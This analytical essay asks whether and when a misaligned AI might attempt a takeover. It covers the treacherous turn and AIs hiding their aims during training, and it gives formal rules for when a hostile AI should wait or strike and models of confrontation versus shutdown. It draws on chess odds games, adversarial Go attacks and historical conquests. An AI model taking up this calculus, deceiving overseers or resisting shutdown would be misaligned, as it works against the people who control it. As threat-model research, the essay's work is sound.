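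Trammell and Aschenbrenner give one reason for hope. As people get richer, each further purchase matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they should be willing to give up more for safety. Risk could then rise for a time and fall afterwards, provided governments act on that willingness. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also cite the philosopher David Thorstad, who complains that people have mostly asserted that humanity is passing through a temporary period of danger without defending the claim strongly.

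People could try to make a victory final in three main ways. One is to learn how to give AIs goals that people can live with. This would last only if the method kept working on every more capable AI that anyone built later, or if those AIs helped solve the problem for their successors.

People could also build defences that stay ahead of any attacker. Carlsmith thinks people should try to ensure that no single AI is ever able to take over the world. But he expects the defenders may have to rely on other powerful AIs, which could join the attacker and win with it. Such a defence would protect people permanently only if the AIs guarding them could not, or would not, cooperate against them.

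People could also stop building more capable AIs. How much this helps depends on where the danger comes from. Gan separates the danger of each step to a stronger model from the danger of using the current model. A pause removes the first danger while it lasts, but the second continues every month. If existing AIs were already dangerous, people would still have to make them safe or switch them off. A ban would also have to last. If it had a 1 percent chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 63 percent chance of collapsing within a century, and the winner would still be undecided when it did.

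All three would probably need occasional repairs, and the means of making repairs can fail too. Yudkowsky gives the example of Viking 1, a spacecraft that landed on Mars in the 1970s and could receive new software by radio. In November 1982, engineers sent an update to help with its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the lander's antenna, so the lander could not receive a correction, and NASA never regained contact.

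## Which side sets the date

If the outcome depends so much on the date of the contest, it matters who chooses the date. People who expect AI to win can argue that the AI would choose it, by hiding its aims and doing its work well until it was almost sure to succeed. In the three-period calculation, the contest would then always happen in the late period, when the AI wins 95 percent of the time.

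Bostrom named this behaviour the "treacherous turn" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The AI cooperates while it is weak because cooperation earns it trust and freedom. It turns on people without warning once they can no longer stop it. Until then, people can learn little about its aims from its good conduct.

This answer defends the claim of eventual advantage against the problem of timing, but only if the AI can wait. If it waits until next year, it must still be running then, with the same goals and an opportunity to act.

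### What an AI could lose by waiting

First, a waiting AI could lose its goals. Training adjusts an AI's internal settings so that it repeats whatever behaviour scored well. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith sets out what an AI would need to bide its time through this process. It would have to know that it was in training and what its trainers rewarded, care about what happened after the current task ended, and conclude that scoring well now would bring more power later, to itself or to other AIs. The usual argument is that scoring well also protects the AI's goals, because training would not change an AI that already does what its trainers reward.

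Carlsmith doubts that the protection would be complete. He imagines an altruist who agrees to stack bricks in the desert for a million years in exchange for billions of dollars to give away afterward. All that time, a machine adjusts the altruist's brain to make good brick-stacking more likely. The altruist might hope that trying as hard as possible would leave the machine nothing to improve except their skill. Carlsmith thinks they could easily come out loving well-laid bricks and revolted by crooked ones. Tastes and habits of attention are part of both a person's skill and their values, so it is hard to change the skill without changing the values.

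Carlsmith credits a second problem to the researcher Katja Grace. Suppose an AI secretly wants to fill the world with paperclips and behaves well until it gets the chance. An AI that secretly wanted staples would behave equally well. Both would get the same scores in training, so training wouldn't stop the paperclip goal from drifting into the staple goal. Carlsmith guesses that a paperclip AI that foresaw this wouldn't bother pretending.

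An AI might tolerate smaller changes to its goals. An AI that wants paperclips would still be fairly happy to hand the future to one that wants *blue* paperclips. But many small changes can add up to one that the original AI would not accept, and after each change a slightly different AI judges the next. Nobody knows how far goals would drift. Carlsmith suspects they would change a lot if they kept changing under strict training.

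The date of the contest depends on the first AI with a real chance of winning. That AI might be very good at breaking into computers and still not know how to control its own training, though a superintelligence could perhaps find a way to protect its goals.

The AI could also be replaced by a successor, since AI companies regularly update their models. The successor may be more capable, have better access to the company's computers and have different goals. For the old model's goals, that is as bad as defeat. Companies also drop models for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a rival's better product.

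People could also discover what the AI wants. The longer it hides its goals, the more time researchers have to catch it making a mistake or to find a way to read an AI's goals from its internal workings.

Finally, another AI could beat humanity first. One forum writer divides an AI's chance of beating humanity by the number of AIs competing to do so. Suppose that the chance starts at 1 percent and doubles every year. If the number of competitors grows by half each year, the AI gains by waiting. If the number triples each year, the AI's prospects only get worse, so its best option is to attack immediately, even with a 1 percent chance of winning. In this model, the AIs that improve slowest are the most likely to attack early.

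Two competing AIs might also agree to pursue a mixture of their goals, weighted by each one's strength, and attack together when they were ready. But each would have to trust the other to keep the agreement after humanity had lost, and each could win people's favour before the attack by reporting the other.

### Whether successors would share its goals

Replacement is usually a loss for an AI only if its successor wants something different. As Carlsmith notes, the AI need not survive to get what it wants, provided that later AIs work towards the same result. An AI that wants paperclips loses nothing by being replaced if it expects the next model to want them too, since a more capable AI will then be pursuing the same goal. An AI that wants to be in charge itself would lose by being replaced, whatever its successor wanted.

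An alignment researcher, who works on giving AIs the goals people intend, finds this kind of patience implausible. It would require one generation of AI to start acting covertly, care only about taking over the world, identify with future models and decide to wait for them. He expects any tendency towards covert behaviour to change gradually from one generation to the next. Companies give each generation more freedom and longer tasks than the last, so if the tendency were growing, people would see small covert acts long before any AI could take over.

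In reply, another researcher asks us to imagine one level of ability at which AIs can reliably hide their aims and a higher one at which they can take over. If the levels are far apart, every generation between them will look well behaved. Researchers can then study only the clumsy schemers below the first level, which may differ in important ways from the skilled ones above it. If AI research speeds up enough, researchers may also have very little time to study them.

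This reply works best if the AIs between the two levels have compatible goals. If they don't, each faces replacement by one whose goals conflict with its own, and some will probably take risks or offer people a deal. The dispute therefore depends on how training shapes goals. If training gives successive models the same unintended goal, an AI can safely leave the attempt to its successors. If goals drift as Grace suggests, two generations could behave identically but have unrelated goals. An AI deciding whether to wait would need to know which of these is true, which nobody currently knows.

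### A rule for waiting

We can put all these dangers together as a yearly risk, *q*, that the AI loses its opportunity. Let *p*(*t*) be its chance of winning if it makes its attempt in year *t*. An attempt planned for next year can succeed only if the opportunity survives until then, so its overall chance is (1 − *q*) × *p*(*t* + 1). The AI should wait another year if this is more than *p*(*t*), which means that:

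[*p*(*t* + 1) − *p*(*t*)] / *p*(*t*) > *q* / (1 − *q*)

The left side is the proportional gain in the AI's chance of winning. The right side is slightly more than *q* when the risk is small, but the gap grows with the risk. It is 5.3 percent for a yearly risk of 5 percent and 33 percent for a risk of 25 percent. Roughly, the AI should wait as long as the yearly proportional gain in its chance of winning exceeds the yearly risk of losing the opportunity.

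The table applies the rule to an invented win curve. The last two columns give the AI's overall chance of winning, seen from year 0, if it plans its attempt for the year in that row.

| Year | Chance of winning an attempt | Gain on the year before | Overall chance at 25% yearly risk | Overall chance at 5% yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | – | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% | 7.5% | 9.5% |
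| 2 | 20% | 100% | 11.3% | 18.1% |
| 3 | 35% | 75% | 14.8% | 30.0% |
| 4 | 50% | 43% | 15.8% | 40.7% |
| 5 | 60% | 20% | 14.2% | 46.4% |
| 6 | 66% | 10% | 11.7% | 48.5% |

At a yearly risk of 25 percent, the AI should wait for year 4, because the gain of 43 percent is more than the 33 percent it needs. The next gain, 20 percent, is too small to justify waiting longer. In year 4 the AI is as likely to lose as to win, so its chance of winning is far below the near certainty of the treacherous turn. At a yearly risk of 5 percent, even the last gain of 10 percent is enough, so the AI should wait through year 6.

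Whether an AI should wait depends only on the proportional gain in its chance of winning. An AI with a 5 percent chance should wait if that chance will soon double, but if it will never improve, the AI should try now or not at all. A low chance of winning therefore doesn't guarantee that an AI will hold back.

People can use the rule too. If they raise the AI's yearly risk of losing its opportunity from 5 to 25 percent, its best overall chance of winning falls from 49 to 16 percent. At 60 percent, its best plan is to attack at once, which makes an attempt certain but gives it only a 5 percent chance of winning. People would probably win that contest, but milder pressure might have prevented it. At 25 percent, the AI has about a 68 percent chance of losing its opportunity before year 4, in which case it never makes an attempt.

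The pressure also helps people less if the next AI has equally dangerous goals and is just as hard to stop.

The rule covers only one year ahead, which can be too short. Suppose the AI's chance stays at 5 percent for years 0 to 2 and jumps to 95 percent in year 3. Under the rule, it would attack immediately, with a 5 percent chance. At a yearly risk of 25 percent, waiting for the jump would give it an overall chance of about 40 percent. An AI that foresaw the jump would compare every possible date.

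The AI might not foresee the jump, or it might overrate its chances and attack far too soon. Some forum users think that an AI with even a 5 percent chance of taking over would be rational enough to time its attempt well. Others reply that it could understand the outside world very well and still reason badly about its own future goals, because its training may not have taught it to think about them.

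### When peace pays better

The AI has options besides fighting now or later. For Carlsmith, the strategy makes sense only if the power an AI can expect is large enough and likely enough to justify the effort, given its other goals and its tolerance for risk. The AI might do better by trading its work for resources, or by telling people what it wants and bargaining for some of it.

Let *W* be the value to the AI of winning, *L* the value of an attempt that fails, and *S* the value of its best peaceful option. With a chance *p* of winning, it should make an attempt only if:

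*pW* + (1 − *p*)*L* > *S*, or equivalently *p* > (*S* − *L*) / (*W* − *L*)

If winning is worth 100, failing is worth 0 and the best peaceful option is worth 30, the AI needs a better than 30 percent chance of winning to gain by trying. An AI that wants to turn galaxies into paperclips could never get much of that by agreement, so it might accept very low odds. An AI with modest aims might get 90 percent of what it wants peacefully, and then it would need a better than 90 percent chance.

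Suppose that in year 0, when the AI in the table faces a yearly risk of 25 percent, people offer it a permanent deal worth 30. Its best plan for a takeover is worth only 15.8, so it should accept. But if it is still running in year 4, an attempt will be worth 50 and the deal will still be worth 30. It will then have an incentive to break its promise, and people who foresee this have little reason to offer the deal.

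### Why the weakening side fights early

Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and they use it to explain why wars happen. Wars need explaining because fighting destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over, so both would end up with more if they divided it peacefully in line with their chances of winning.

In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon gave three possible explanations for why two sides fight instead of settling. They may not know each other's strength or resolve, the prize may be impossible to divide, or they may be unable to commit themselves to an agreement. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that the second explanation is a case of the third. Two countries that want the same indivisible territory could draw lots for it, with the same odds as a war and none of the destruction. They don't because the loser could refuse to hand it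 over.

A preventive war is one that a country starts because it expects to be weaker later. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, explains that the rising country would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, and the declining country would like to accept, since both would prefer this to war. But both know the promise will be worthless once the rising country is dominant, so the declining country may attack while it still can.

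Powell worked out how large the change in power has to be. Two sides share benefits worth 1 in each period, with a total present value of *B*. At time *t*, the rising side could secure *M*₁(*t*) by fighting, and the declining side *M*₂(*t*). Both sides multiply the value of anything one period away by *δ*, which is close to 1 if they are patient.

To buy peace now, the rising side can give up everything in the current period and promise more later. It can't credibly promise to keep less than *M*₁(*t* + 1) for itself, though, because next period it could get that much by fighting. So it can offer at most 1 + *δ*[*B* − *M*₁(*t* + 1)]. If the declining side could get more than this by fighting, it fights. Rearranged, the condition for war is:

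*δM*₁(*t* + 1) − *M*₁(*t*) > *B* − [*M*₁(*t*) + *M*₂(*t*)]

The left side of the inequality measures how far power shifts in one period. The right side measures the total losses the two parties would avoid by not fighting. War follows when the shift is larger than those losses.

The condition is simpler when the sides are patient and the shift happens all at once. If the rising side's chance of winning goes up by Δ and a war destroys a fraction *d* of what is at stake, the declining side fights when Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*. Suppose people expect an AI's chance of beating them to jump from 5 to 50 percent. They should fight now if war would destroy less than about 31 percent of what is at stake. If the same rise comes in four yearly steps, as in the table, no step is larger than 15 points, and fighting early is worthwhile only if it would destroy less than about 13 percent.

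Switching off one suspicious AI does much less damage than a war between countries. If people lost 5 percent of what was at stake by switching it off, an expected rise of a little over 5 percentage points in the AI's chance of winning would be reason enough to do it. The loss grows as hospitals and businesses come to depend on the AI, which is another reason to act early.

Both sides can grow weaker at the same time. People are losing ground to AI in general, and the AI now in use may be losing ground to the model that will replace it. Each side then has a reason to fight early, when the AI's chance of winning is low.

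But people will act early only if they know what they are facing, and Powell's condition assumes that they do. In his account of the 1930s, Britain and France were unsure how much Hitler wanted, so they made larger and larger concessions in the hope of satisfying him. Britain went to war after it became confident that nothing it was willing to give would be enough. A patient AI would try to keep people making concessions, and if they discovered its aims, the contest would probably begin much sooner than the AI wanted.

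Powell also describes a route to war that doesn't require a shift in power. A country may attack because paying for defences forever would cost more than trying to remove the threat once. Governments that had to guard against their own AIs year after year could reach the same conclusion.

A commitment problem does not have to end in war. Liu and Wen (2021), in *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?*, model a rising country that deliberately leaves trade barriers in place. Both countries lose some trade, but the declining country has less to gain from a trade war, so it may decide not to start one. They cite another model in which the declining side avoids full-scale war by using low-level conflict to slow its rival's rise. Limits on an AI's computing power could have a similar effect, since people who expect to lose ground slowly are under less pressure to act immediately.

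Other governments might set the date, rather than the AI or its makers. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers what those governments would do if they believed that powerful AI was about to let the United States threaten their survival. They might attack first, even at some risk of nuclear war. The United States could promise restraint, but an aggressive government could make the same promise, wait until it had a decisive strategic advantage and then break it. A sincere government could change its mind once it had that much power, or lose office to a less sincere one. Patell and Guest think restraint could still work if the other governments were uncertain about the danger, because then they would need only some reassurance. An AI that made a promise to people could also be insincere or change its mind once it had more power, and its makers could retrain it afterward.

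### A formal model of the confrontation

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, puts both sides into one model (AGI is artificial general intelligence, an AI with broadly human-level abilities or better). In each period that the AI runs, it receives a reward *r*. If it stays under human control, people shut it down with probability *p* per period. It can instead "confront" them, which costs it *C* once and always succeeds, and after that nobody can shut it down. It multiplies the value of a reward one period away by γ. The two choices are worth:

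Cooperating: *r* / [1 − γ(1 − *p*)]

Confronting: γ*r* / (1 − γ) − *C*

For a patient AI with γ = 0.99 and a 1 percent risk of shutdown per period, cooperation is worth about 50 periods of reward and confrontation about 99, minus any reward lost in the conflict. It should therefore confront people if that loss is less than about 49 periods of reward. For an AI with γ = 0.9 and a 10 percent risk, the threshold is about 3.7 periods.

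Saklakov then lets people respond by either trusting the AI or shutting it down first, with each side knowing the other's incentives. His main theorem is that if the AI would lose nothing by confronting people, no stable peace exists, and either the AI attacks or people shut it down. Peace can last if the AI would lose something, which is always true of an AI that puts a huge penalty on harming people.

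The most important assumption is that a takeover always succeeds, since this settles in advance who would win. If an attempt can fail, and failure means shutdown, the result changes. With γ = 0.99, a 1 percent risk of shutdown per period and no cost, the AI should confront people only if its chance of success is above about 51 percent. If the risk of shutdown were 10 percent, a chance of about 9 percent would be enough. So in the model, a small risk of shutdown is no longer enough to make a patient AI attack unless it has about an even chance of winning.

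The AI in the model is certain to succeed from the start, so it also gains nothing by becoming stronger first and should attack immediately or never. Saklakov acknowledges in a footnote that the analysis would be more complex if waiting improved the AI's chances. But the treacherous turn describes that situation, and the waiting rule covers it.

Another assumption makes the AI too peaceful. Its reward per period is the same before and after a takeover, so winning gains it only safety from shutdown. If people would never shut it down, it could only lose by confronting them. A real AI might want control of the world's factories for its own purposes, and then a promise never to shut it down would not satisfy it.

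Saklakov concludes that a misaligned AI will almost inevitably have an incentive to remove people's ability to shut it down, but the AI gains by confronting people in only two of the six cases in his table. In the other four it loses, either because confrontation does it too much harm or because it cares too little about the future.

The theorem has a gap as well. If the AI is exactly indifferent between fighting and cooperating, and people trust it, neither side can do better by changing its choice, so peace is a fragile equilibrium. Saklakov needs a further argument to rule it out. "Conflict" in the theorem also includes people switching off an AI that hasn't done anything yet, so someone could accept the theorem in full and still expect people to win.

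People would also have to know the AI's incentives to respond as the theorem requires. Saklakov himself argues that for a complex AI, checking them could take more computation than anyone can manage. People would then have to decide whether to shut the AI down without knowing whether it would ever attack.

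## How much an advantage in skill is worth

An AI that made its attempt early would start with far fewer resources than the people opposing it. Its chance of winning would depend on how far skill can make up for a bad position. Chess players have measured this quite closely. The evidence from war is much rougher, but war is more like this conflict than chess is.

### Chess without a knight, a rook or a queen

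Chess players compare their strength with a rating. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than another's, the stronger player can expect this share of the points, counting a draw as half a win:

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

In chess, a player rated 200 points higher than an opponent is expected to score about 76 percent of the game points, and one rated 1,000 points higher about 99.7 percent. International Masters are usually rated around 2400 and grandmasters around 2500 or higher. According to VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*, a news report from January 2025, the top human player, Magnus Carlsen, was rated 2833 and the best programs above 3600.

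In a handicap game, or game at odds, the stronger player starts without a piece. If the players then score equally, the missing piece has cancelled out the difference in skill.

For a long time, an extra knight was enough for a grandmaster to beat a computer. In April 2020, the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon won a six-game match 5–1 against Komodo, the 2019 computer world champion, which started each game a knight down. Doggers reports in *Smerdon Beats Komodo 5-1 With Knight Odds* that about three quarters of the predictions before the match favored Komodo.

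That November, a newer version called Komodo Dragon started two pawns down against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, and beat him 6.5–1.5. In the online discussion afterwards, one user suggested a program that would look for positions in which nearly every reply was a mistake, and thought it could easily beat the best human even without a rook. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster on the Komodo team, disagreed. He wrote in *Dragon versus Nakamura* (Kaufman, 2020) that he believed no engine would ever beat a top player in a series of rapid games (roughly 10 to 60 minutes each) if it started without a rook.

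Kaufman now uses his home computers to run versions of the open-source program Leela Chess Zero that play odds games against anyone on the website Lichess. These programs are much like the one the user had in mind. The table gives the main results, with Komodo's match for comparison.

| Program starts without | Opponent | Time per player | Program's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight (Komodo) | Smerdon, 2020 | 15 min + 10 sec a move | 1–5 |
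| Knight | Navara, March 2024 | Mostly 3 min + 2 sec | 3–7 |
| Knight | Lenderman, 2024 | 15 min + 10 sec | 15–3 |
| Knight | Liang, December 2024 | Blitz and rapid | 9.5–4.5 |
| Knight | Benjamin, January 2025 | 60 min + 30 sec | 3.5–4.5 |
| Knight | Caruana, January 2025 | 3 min + 2 sec | 8.5–0.5 |
| Rook | Nakamura, mid-2025 | 3 min + 2 sec | 9.5–4.5 |
| Rook | 17 players, average rating 2166, November 2025 | 90 min + 30 sec | 22–9 |
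| Queen, for the opponent's knight | Xiong, March 2026 | 3 min + 1 sec | 14–20 |

Leela lost heavily to Navara but beat Liang, who had almost the same rating, nine months later. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) attributes the improvement to a neural network made for odds games. The developers trained it on games against a program that imitated strong human players (Marcogio9, *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*, 2024).

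The classical match against Joel Benjamin, a 60-year-old grandmaster who had advised IBM's Deep Blue team in 1997, was much closer. He won his first two games by keeping the position closed, which programs have long handled badly. In the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025), Kaufman gives the final score as two wins for Benjamin, one for Leela and five draws. The day after the match ended, Fabiano Caruana, then ranked second in the world, played nine blitz games at the same odds and managed only one draw.

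Caruana is far stronger than Benjamin, but he had three minutes and Benjamin had an hour. The rook-odds results allow a more careful comparison of fast and slow games. In blitz against players from the world's top 50, Leela without a rook performed like a human rated 2909. At a classical event in Jerusalem in November 2025, it performed at 2321. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) concludes that the longer games improved human play by about 600 points. The true figure may be a little smaller, because many of the Jerusalem players were teenagers whose ratings probably lagged behind their strength. If the same holds outside chess, an AI with few resources would do better in a fast contest, because its opponents would have less time to think.

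Leela Chess Zero's developers estimate that in classical chess a player rated about 2600 would score evenly against Leela when it starts without a knight, and one rated about 2400 when it starts without a rook. Since the best programs are rated above 3600, a knight is worth roughly 1,000 rating points and a rook roughly 1,200. These figures are loose, because programs earn their ratings against other programs and the odds versions search fewer positions per move. By these estimates, a 1,000-point lead that would score 99.7 percent from an equal start scores only 50 percent if the weaker player has an extra knight and plenty of time.

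Later results count against Kaufman's 2020 forecast. Nakamura lost his blitz match at rook odds by five points, although he had White in eight of the fourteen games. In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, Kaufman (2025) says Nakamura had expected the larger handicap to help him more. By December 2025, the developers reported that Leela was also beating grandmasters by wide margins in rapid games at rook odds. The forecast was about *top* players in rapid games, so it may still be true as he worded it.

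The newest result involves a larger handicap. In March 2026, Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to finish ahead over 30 blitz games in which Leela played without its queen and the human without one knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at the slower of the permitted speeds before anyone won the prize. The winner was Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's strongest blitz players, who had lost on his first day. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average. Draws were fairly easy to get but didn't help anyone win the prize.

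Draws would help humanity, though, because people start out in charge and an AI that could only draw would not have taken over. If we count only wins, Leela won half of its rook-odds games against Nakamura, 58 percent of those in Jerusalem and one of its eight against Benjamin.

### Why it works, and where it stops working

A program that is better at ordinary chess is not always better at playing without its queen. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, tested the chess program Leela without its queen against a fixed opponent. With the standard search, Leela won 23 percent of games when it searched 100 positions per move, 35 percent at 800, and only 25 percent at 20,000. The standard search assumes that the opponent will find the best reply, so the further ahead it looks, the more it rejects traps that a real opponent would fall into.

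Joshi changed the search so that it still went deeper for Leela's own moves but continued to treat the opponent as seeing only a little way ahead. The win rate at 20,000 positions rose to 82 percent.

A player with a losing position therefore needs to know how the other side tends to go wrong. Leela has had a lot of practice at this, since its odds versions had played over a million games by December 2025. An AI planning a takeover could learn about human mistakes from what people have written, but it couldn't rehearse the takeover a million times against real defenders.

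The online results probably overstate Leela's strength somewhat. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people who start winning may get bored and leave, while people who keep losing are intrigued and play on. Leela also moves almost instantly, which tempts its opponents to hurry. One commenter reported resigning sooner than usual because the games were unrated and a rematch was always available. The matches in the table mostly avoid these problems, since the players were known and often had a prize or a reputation to play for.

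Skill also stops being enough when the stronger player has too few options. Another commenter, who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess, played against Leela with both its knights and both its bishops removed. He won within ten games by trading pieces whenever he could. He said Leela had so few pieces left that he could check that he was safe against each of its possible moves. An AI that could act only by writing text that somebody read carefully would be similarly limited, but one that ran a company's computers would have many more options.

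A less skilled player can also win by trying many times, and if one win settles the contest, the earlier losses don't matter. ArnieChipmunk, a player with a much lower title than grandmaster, wrote that he beat Leela at knight odds with White after about 150 attempts.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

In Go, a weaker player has beaten a stronger one without extra material. Go players take turns placing stones on a board and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. The best programs have been far stronger than any human for years, and KataGo is the strongest program with public code.

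Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program. It won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo, though it did not play Go well. It got KataGo to surround one of its groups with a ring of stones, then captured the ring. KataGo rated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. The method also worked against other leading Go programs. Human experts learned it and consistently beat superhuman programs without a computer's help.

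A human can explain the danger to a novice in a few minutes, so the weakness ought to be easy to fix. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three fixes in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024).

KataGo's developer had tried the first defense, adding positions from the attack to the program's training. The improved KataGo never lost to the original attacker. But when Tseng and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 65 percent of its games against the version from December 2023. The developer then added positions from that attack, and a new attacker still won 56 percent of its games against the version from May 2024, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. KataGo needs to examine only about 64 to play better than any human. A different attacker beat the December version 91 percent of the time with an unrelated trick that got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason,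 although this worked less well when KataGo examined more positions.

The second repair consisted of nine rounds in which KataGo learned to beat the latest attacker and the attacker then learned to beat the latest KataGo. The final attacker won 42 percent of its games when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. A new attacker, trained with less than 5 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo, won 81 percent when KataGo examined 512. The third repair gave KataGo a different type of neural network, but the ring trick beat that too.

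As of KataGo's May 2024 version, the repairs had made the attack harder and less reliable but had not got rid of it. A program can be much better than people on average and still make a mistake an amateur would avoid, and fixing one form of the mistake may leave many others.

The nine rounds are also a small example of why timing matters, because the side that had trained most recently tended to win. Each attacker could beat earlier versions of KataGo, and each version of KataGo, given a modest amount of search, could usually beat earlier attackers.

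People who worry about AI takeover can fairly reply that the attackers had an unusual advantage, because they could play a fixed copy of KataGo as often as they liked and it learned nothing between games. A hostile AI might notice that it was losing and change its approach. But before any conflict, its makers could also run copies of it as often as they liked to look for blunders, while the AI would have no copy of humanity to experiment on. The makers would still have to look in the right place, and a computer found the trick against KataGo before people copied it.

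### When the weaker side wins a war

An early AI would be the materially weaker side, so the record of weaker sides in real wars is relevant. In *How the Weak Win Wars*, the political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft (2001) examined wars between 1800 and 1998 in which one side was at least ten times as strong as the other, judging by population and armed forces. The stronger side won about 71 percent of them, but its success rate fell from 88 percent in the first half of the nineteenth century to 45 percent after 1950.

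Arreguín-Toft thought the reason was strategy. When both sides fought in the same way, for example with regular armies in open battle, the stronger side won about 76 percent of the time. When they fought in different ways, as when guerrillas avoided battle with a regular army, the weaker side won about 63 percent.

Other researchers explain the same trend differently. Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson (2009), in *Rage Against the Machines*, studied 286 insurgencies and attributed the trend to motor vehicles. An army that marches and lives off the land has to deal with local people and learns who the rebels are, while an army in armoured vehicles learns much less. Patricia Sullivan (2007), in *War Aims and War Outcomes*, argued that the outcome depends on what the stronger side wants. Major powers do well when they can achieve their aim by force alone, such as seizing territory or removing a government.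 They do worse when they need the other side to change its behaviour, because the result depends on how much suffering each side will put up with.

This record doesn't imply that a weak AI has about a 29 percent chance, mainly because most of the weak winners were defending their own country against an enemy that could withdraw. North Vietnam held out until the Americans went home, and didn't have to conquer the United States. An AI attempting a takeover would have to conquer an opponent that has nowhere else to go.

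The 29 percent figure also leaves out weak countries that gave in without a fight. Those that fought probably had better prospects than those that gave in, so the figure is too high for weak countries in general.

Sullivan's distinction is more useful than the overall rate. Switching off a computer centre takes only force, so people should be good at it. Getting every government and company to stop running a dangerous AI requires their cooperation, and overwhelming strength helps much less with that.

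### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Small forces have sometimes conquered far larger opponents on the opponents' own territory. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later founded the AI Futures Project, collected three cases in his 2020 essay *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro had 168 men when he captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532. Afonso de Albuquerque took the ports of Goa and Malacca for Portugal in 1510 and 1511 with small fleets far from home. Kokotajlo concluded that a modest lead in technology and political and military experience can be enough to take over a region with far more people and wealth.

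The usual reply is that disease and allies helped the Spanish win. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520 and killed the emperor who had just driven the Spanish out. An epidemic had probably killed Atahualpa's father, and the Incas had barely finished the civil war over who would succeed him when the Spanish attacked. Tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans and other enemies of the Aztecs fought beside Cortés in the final siege, so the Spanish were a small part of the army that won.

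Kokotajlo uses Afonso to answer the objection about disease, because the people around the Indian Ocean had long been exposed to the same illnesses as Europeans. But Afonso's conquests were also much smaller. He held a string of ports and did not rule the Indian interior, and he failed to take Aden in 1513.

The point about allies supports Kokotajlo's argument as much as it weakens it, because Cortés needed skill to find out who hated the Aztecs and persuade them to risk their lives with him. An AI might find human allies in the same way, but its chances would then depend on how many people were willing to join it and whether they understood what they were helping with, which intelligence alone doesn't determine.

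We also remember these three because they won. Pánfilo de Narváez had Spanish weapons and soldiers too. In 1528 he marched into Florida with about 300 men, and only four of them reached Mexico City, eight years later. Anyone estimating a Spanish expedition's chances before it sailed would need to count the failures too.

Even Cortés lost the first big fight. In June 1520, the Aztecs drove him out of their capital and killed hundreds of his men. He retreated to his allies in Tlaxcala, rebuilt his army and came back the next year. If the Aztecs had finished him off during the retreat, he would have failed as Narváez did.

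### Numbers in place of genius

The main argument of Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* is that AIs might not need to be smarter than people to defeat them if there were enough AIs. He estimates that whoever trained the first AI with human-level abilities could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for a year. He thinks a population that large would threaten civilisation if its goals conflicted with ours, even if no single copy was a genius.

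The estimate is a division. Let *T* be the number of calculations it takes to train the AI, and *r* the number that one copy needs for each second of work. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so the number of copies that could run for a year is:

*T* / (*r* × 3.15 × 10⁷)

To get 300 million copies, *T* must be about 10¹⁶ times *r*. For example, training might take 10³⁰ calculations, and running a copy might take 10¹⁴ per second.

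The computing power used to train a present-day language model could instead run many copies of it. A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words, and learning from a token takes about three times as much calculation as writing one. In 2025 the Chinese company Alibaba said it had trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, so the same computing power could write about 108 trillion. A copy that wrote 50 tokens a second without stopping would produce about 1.6 billion a year, so that computing power could run roughly 70,000 copies for a year.

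Karnofsky's figure is more than 4,000 times as large. The gap would be smaller for a model that went through heavy further training after its initial training on text. If that made training take ten times as much computing, there would be about 700,000 copies. A large AI company also owns far more computers than one training run needs, and each copy could run around the clock, which is more than four times an office worker's hours. On the other hand, computers usually generate tokens less efficiently than they process them in training. Karnofsky was writing about a future AI, whose training may be vastly larger. For an attempt in the next few years, it would be better to redo the division for the AI in question than to use "hundreds of millions".

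Seventy thousand skilled workers could do a great deal of damage, but they would be comparable to a large company rather than a rival civilisation. The calculation also gives the number of copies that the computers' owner could run, and the owner would normally want them to answer customers' questions or do research. To use them in a conflict, the AI would have to secretly divert them from that work or get hold of other computers.

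Identical copies might cooperate better than people do, as Karnofsky expects if they share the same aims, but they also have identical weaknesses, so anything that fooled one could fool them all. Everyone who learned the ring trick could beat every copy of KataGo, and a million more copies would have lost the same way. A million people are less likely to make the same mistake at the same time.

### What the rules of a game leave out

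One of the defeats in Leela's knight-odds record in early 2025 was a forfeit, after Windows updated itself mid-game and restarted the computer. Kaufman did not count this game among its losses. At the Jerusalem event, Leela missed a likely win because the computer crashed. Under the conditions for a later challenge, games won because the engine crashed or lost its connection do not count. These rules make sense for a chess competition, but in a real conflict a machine that stopped running would lose, and its opponents would be trying to make it stop.

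The Lichess challenges also forbid human players from using a computer. Without that rule, anyone with an extra knight and an ordinary chess program could beat Leela easily. People defending themselves against one AI could use other AIs, if those stayed on their side.

The AI would have new options too. Leela cannot bribe the referee, take over its opponent's computer or distract Caruana with a lie. It also has to start the game without its knight, whereas an AI with few resources could first spend months quietly earning money and gaining allies.

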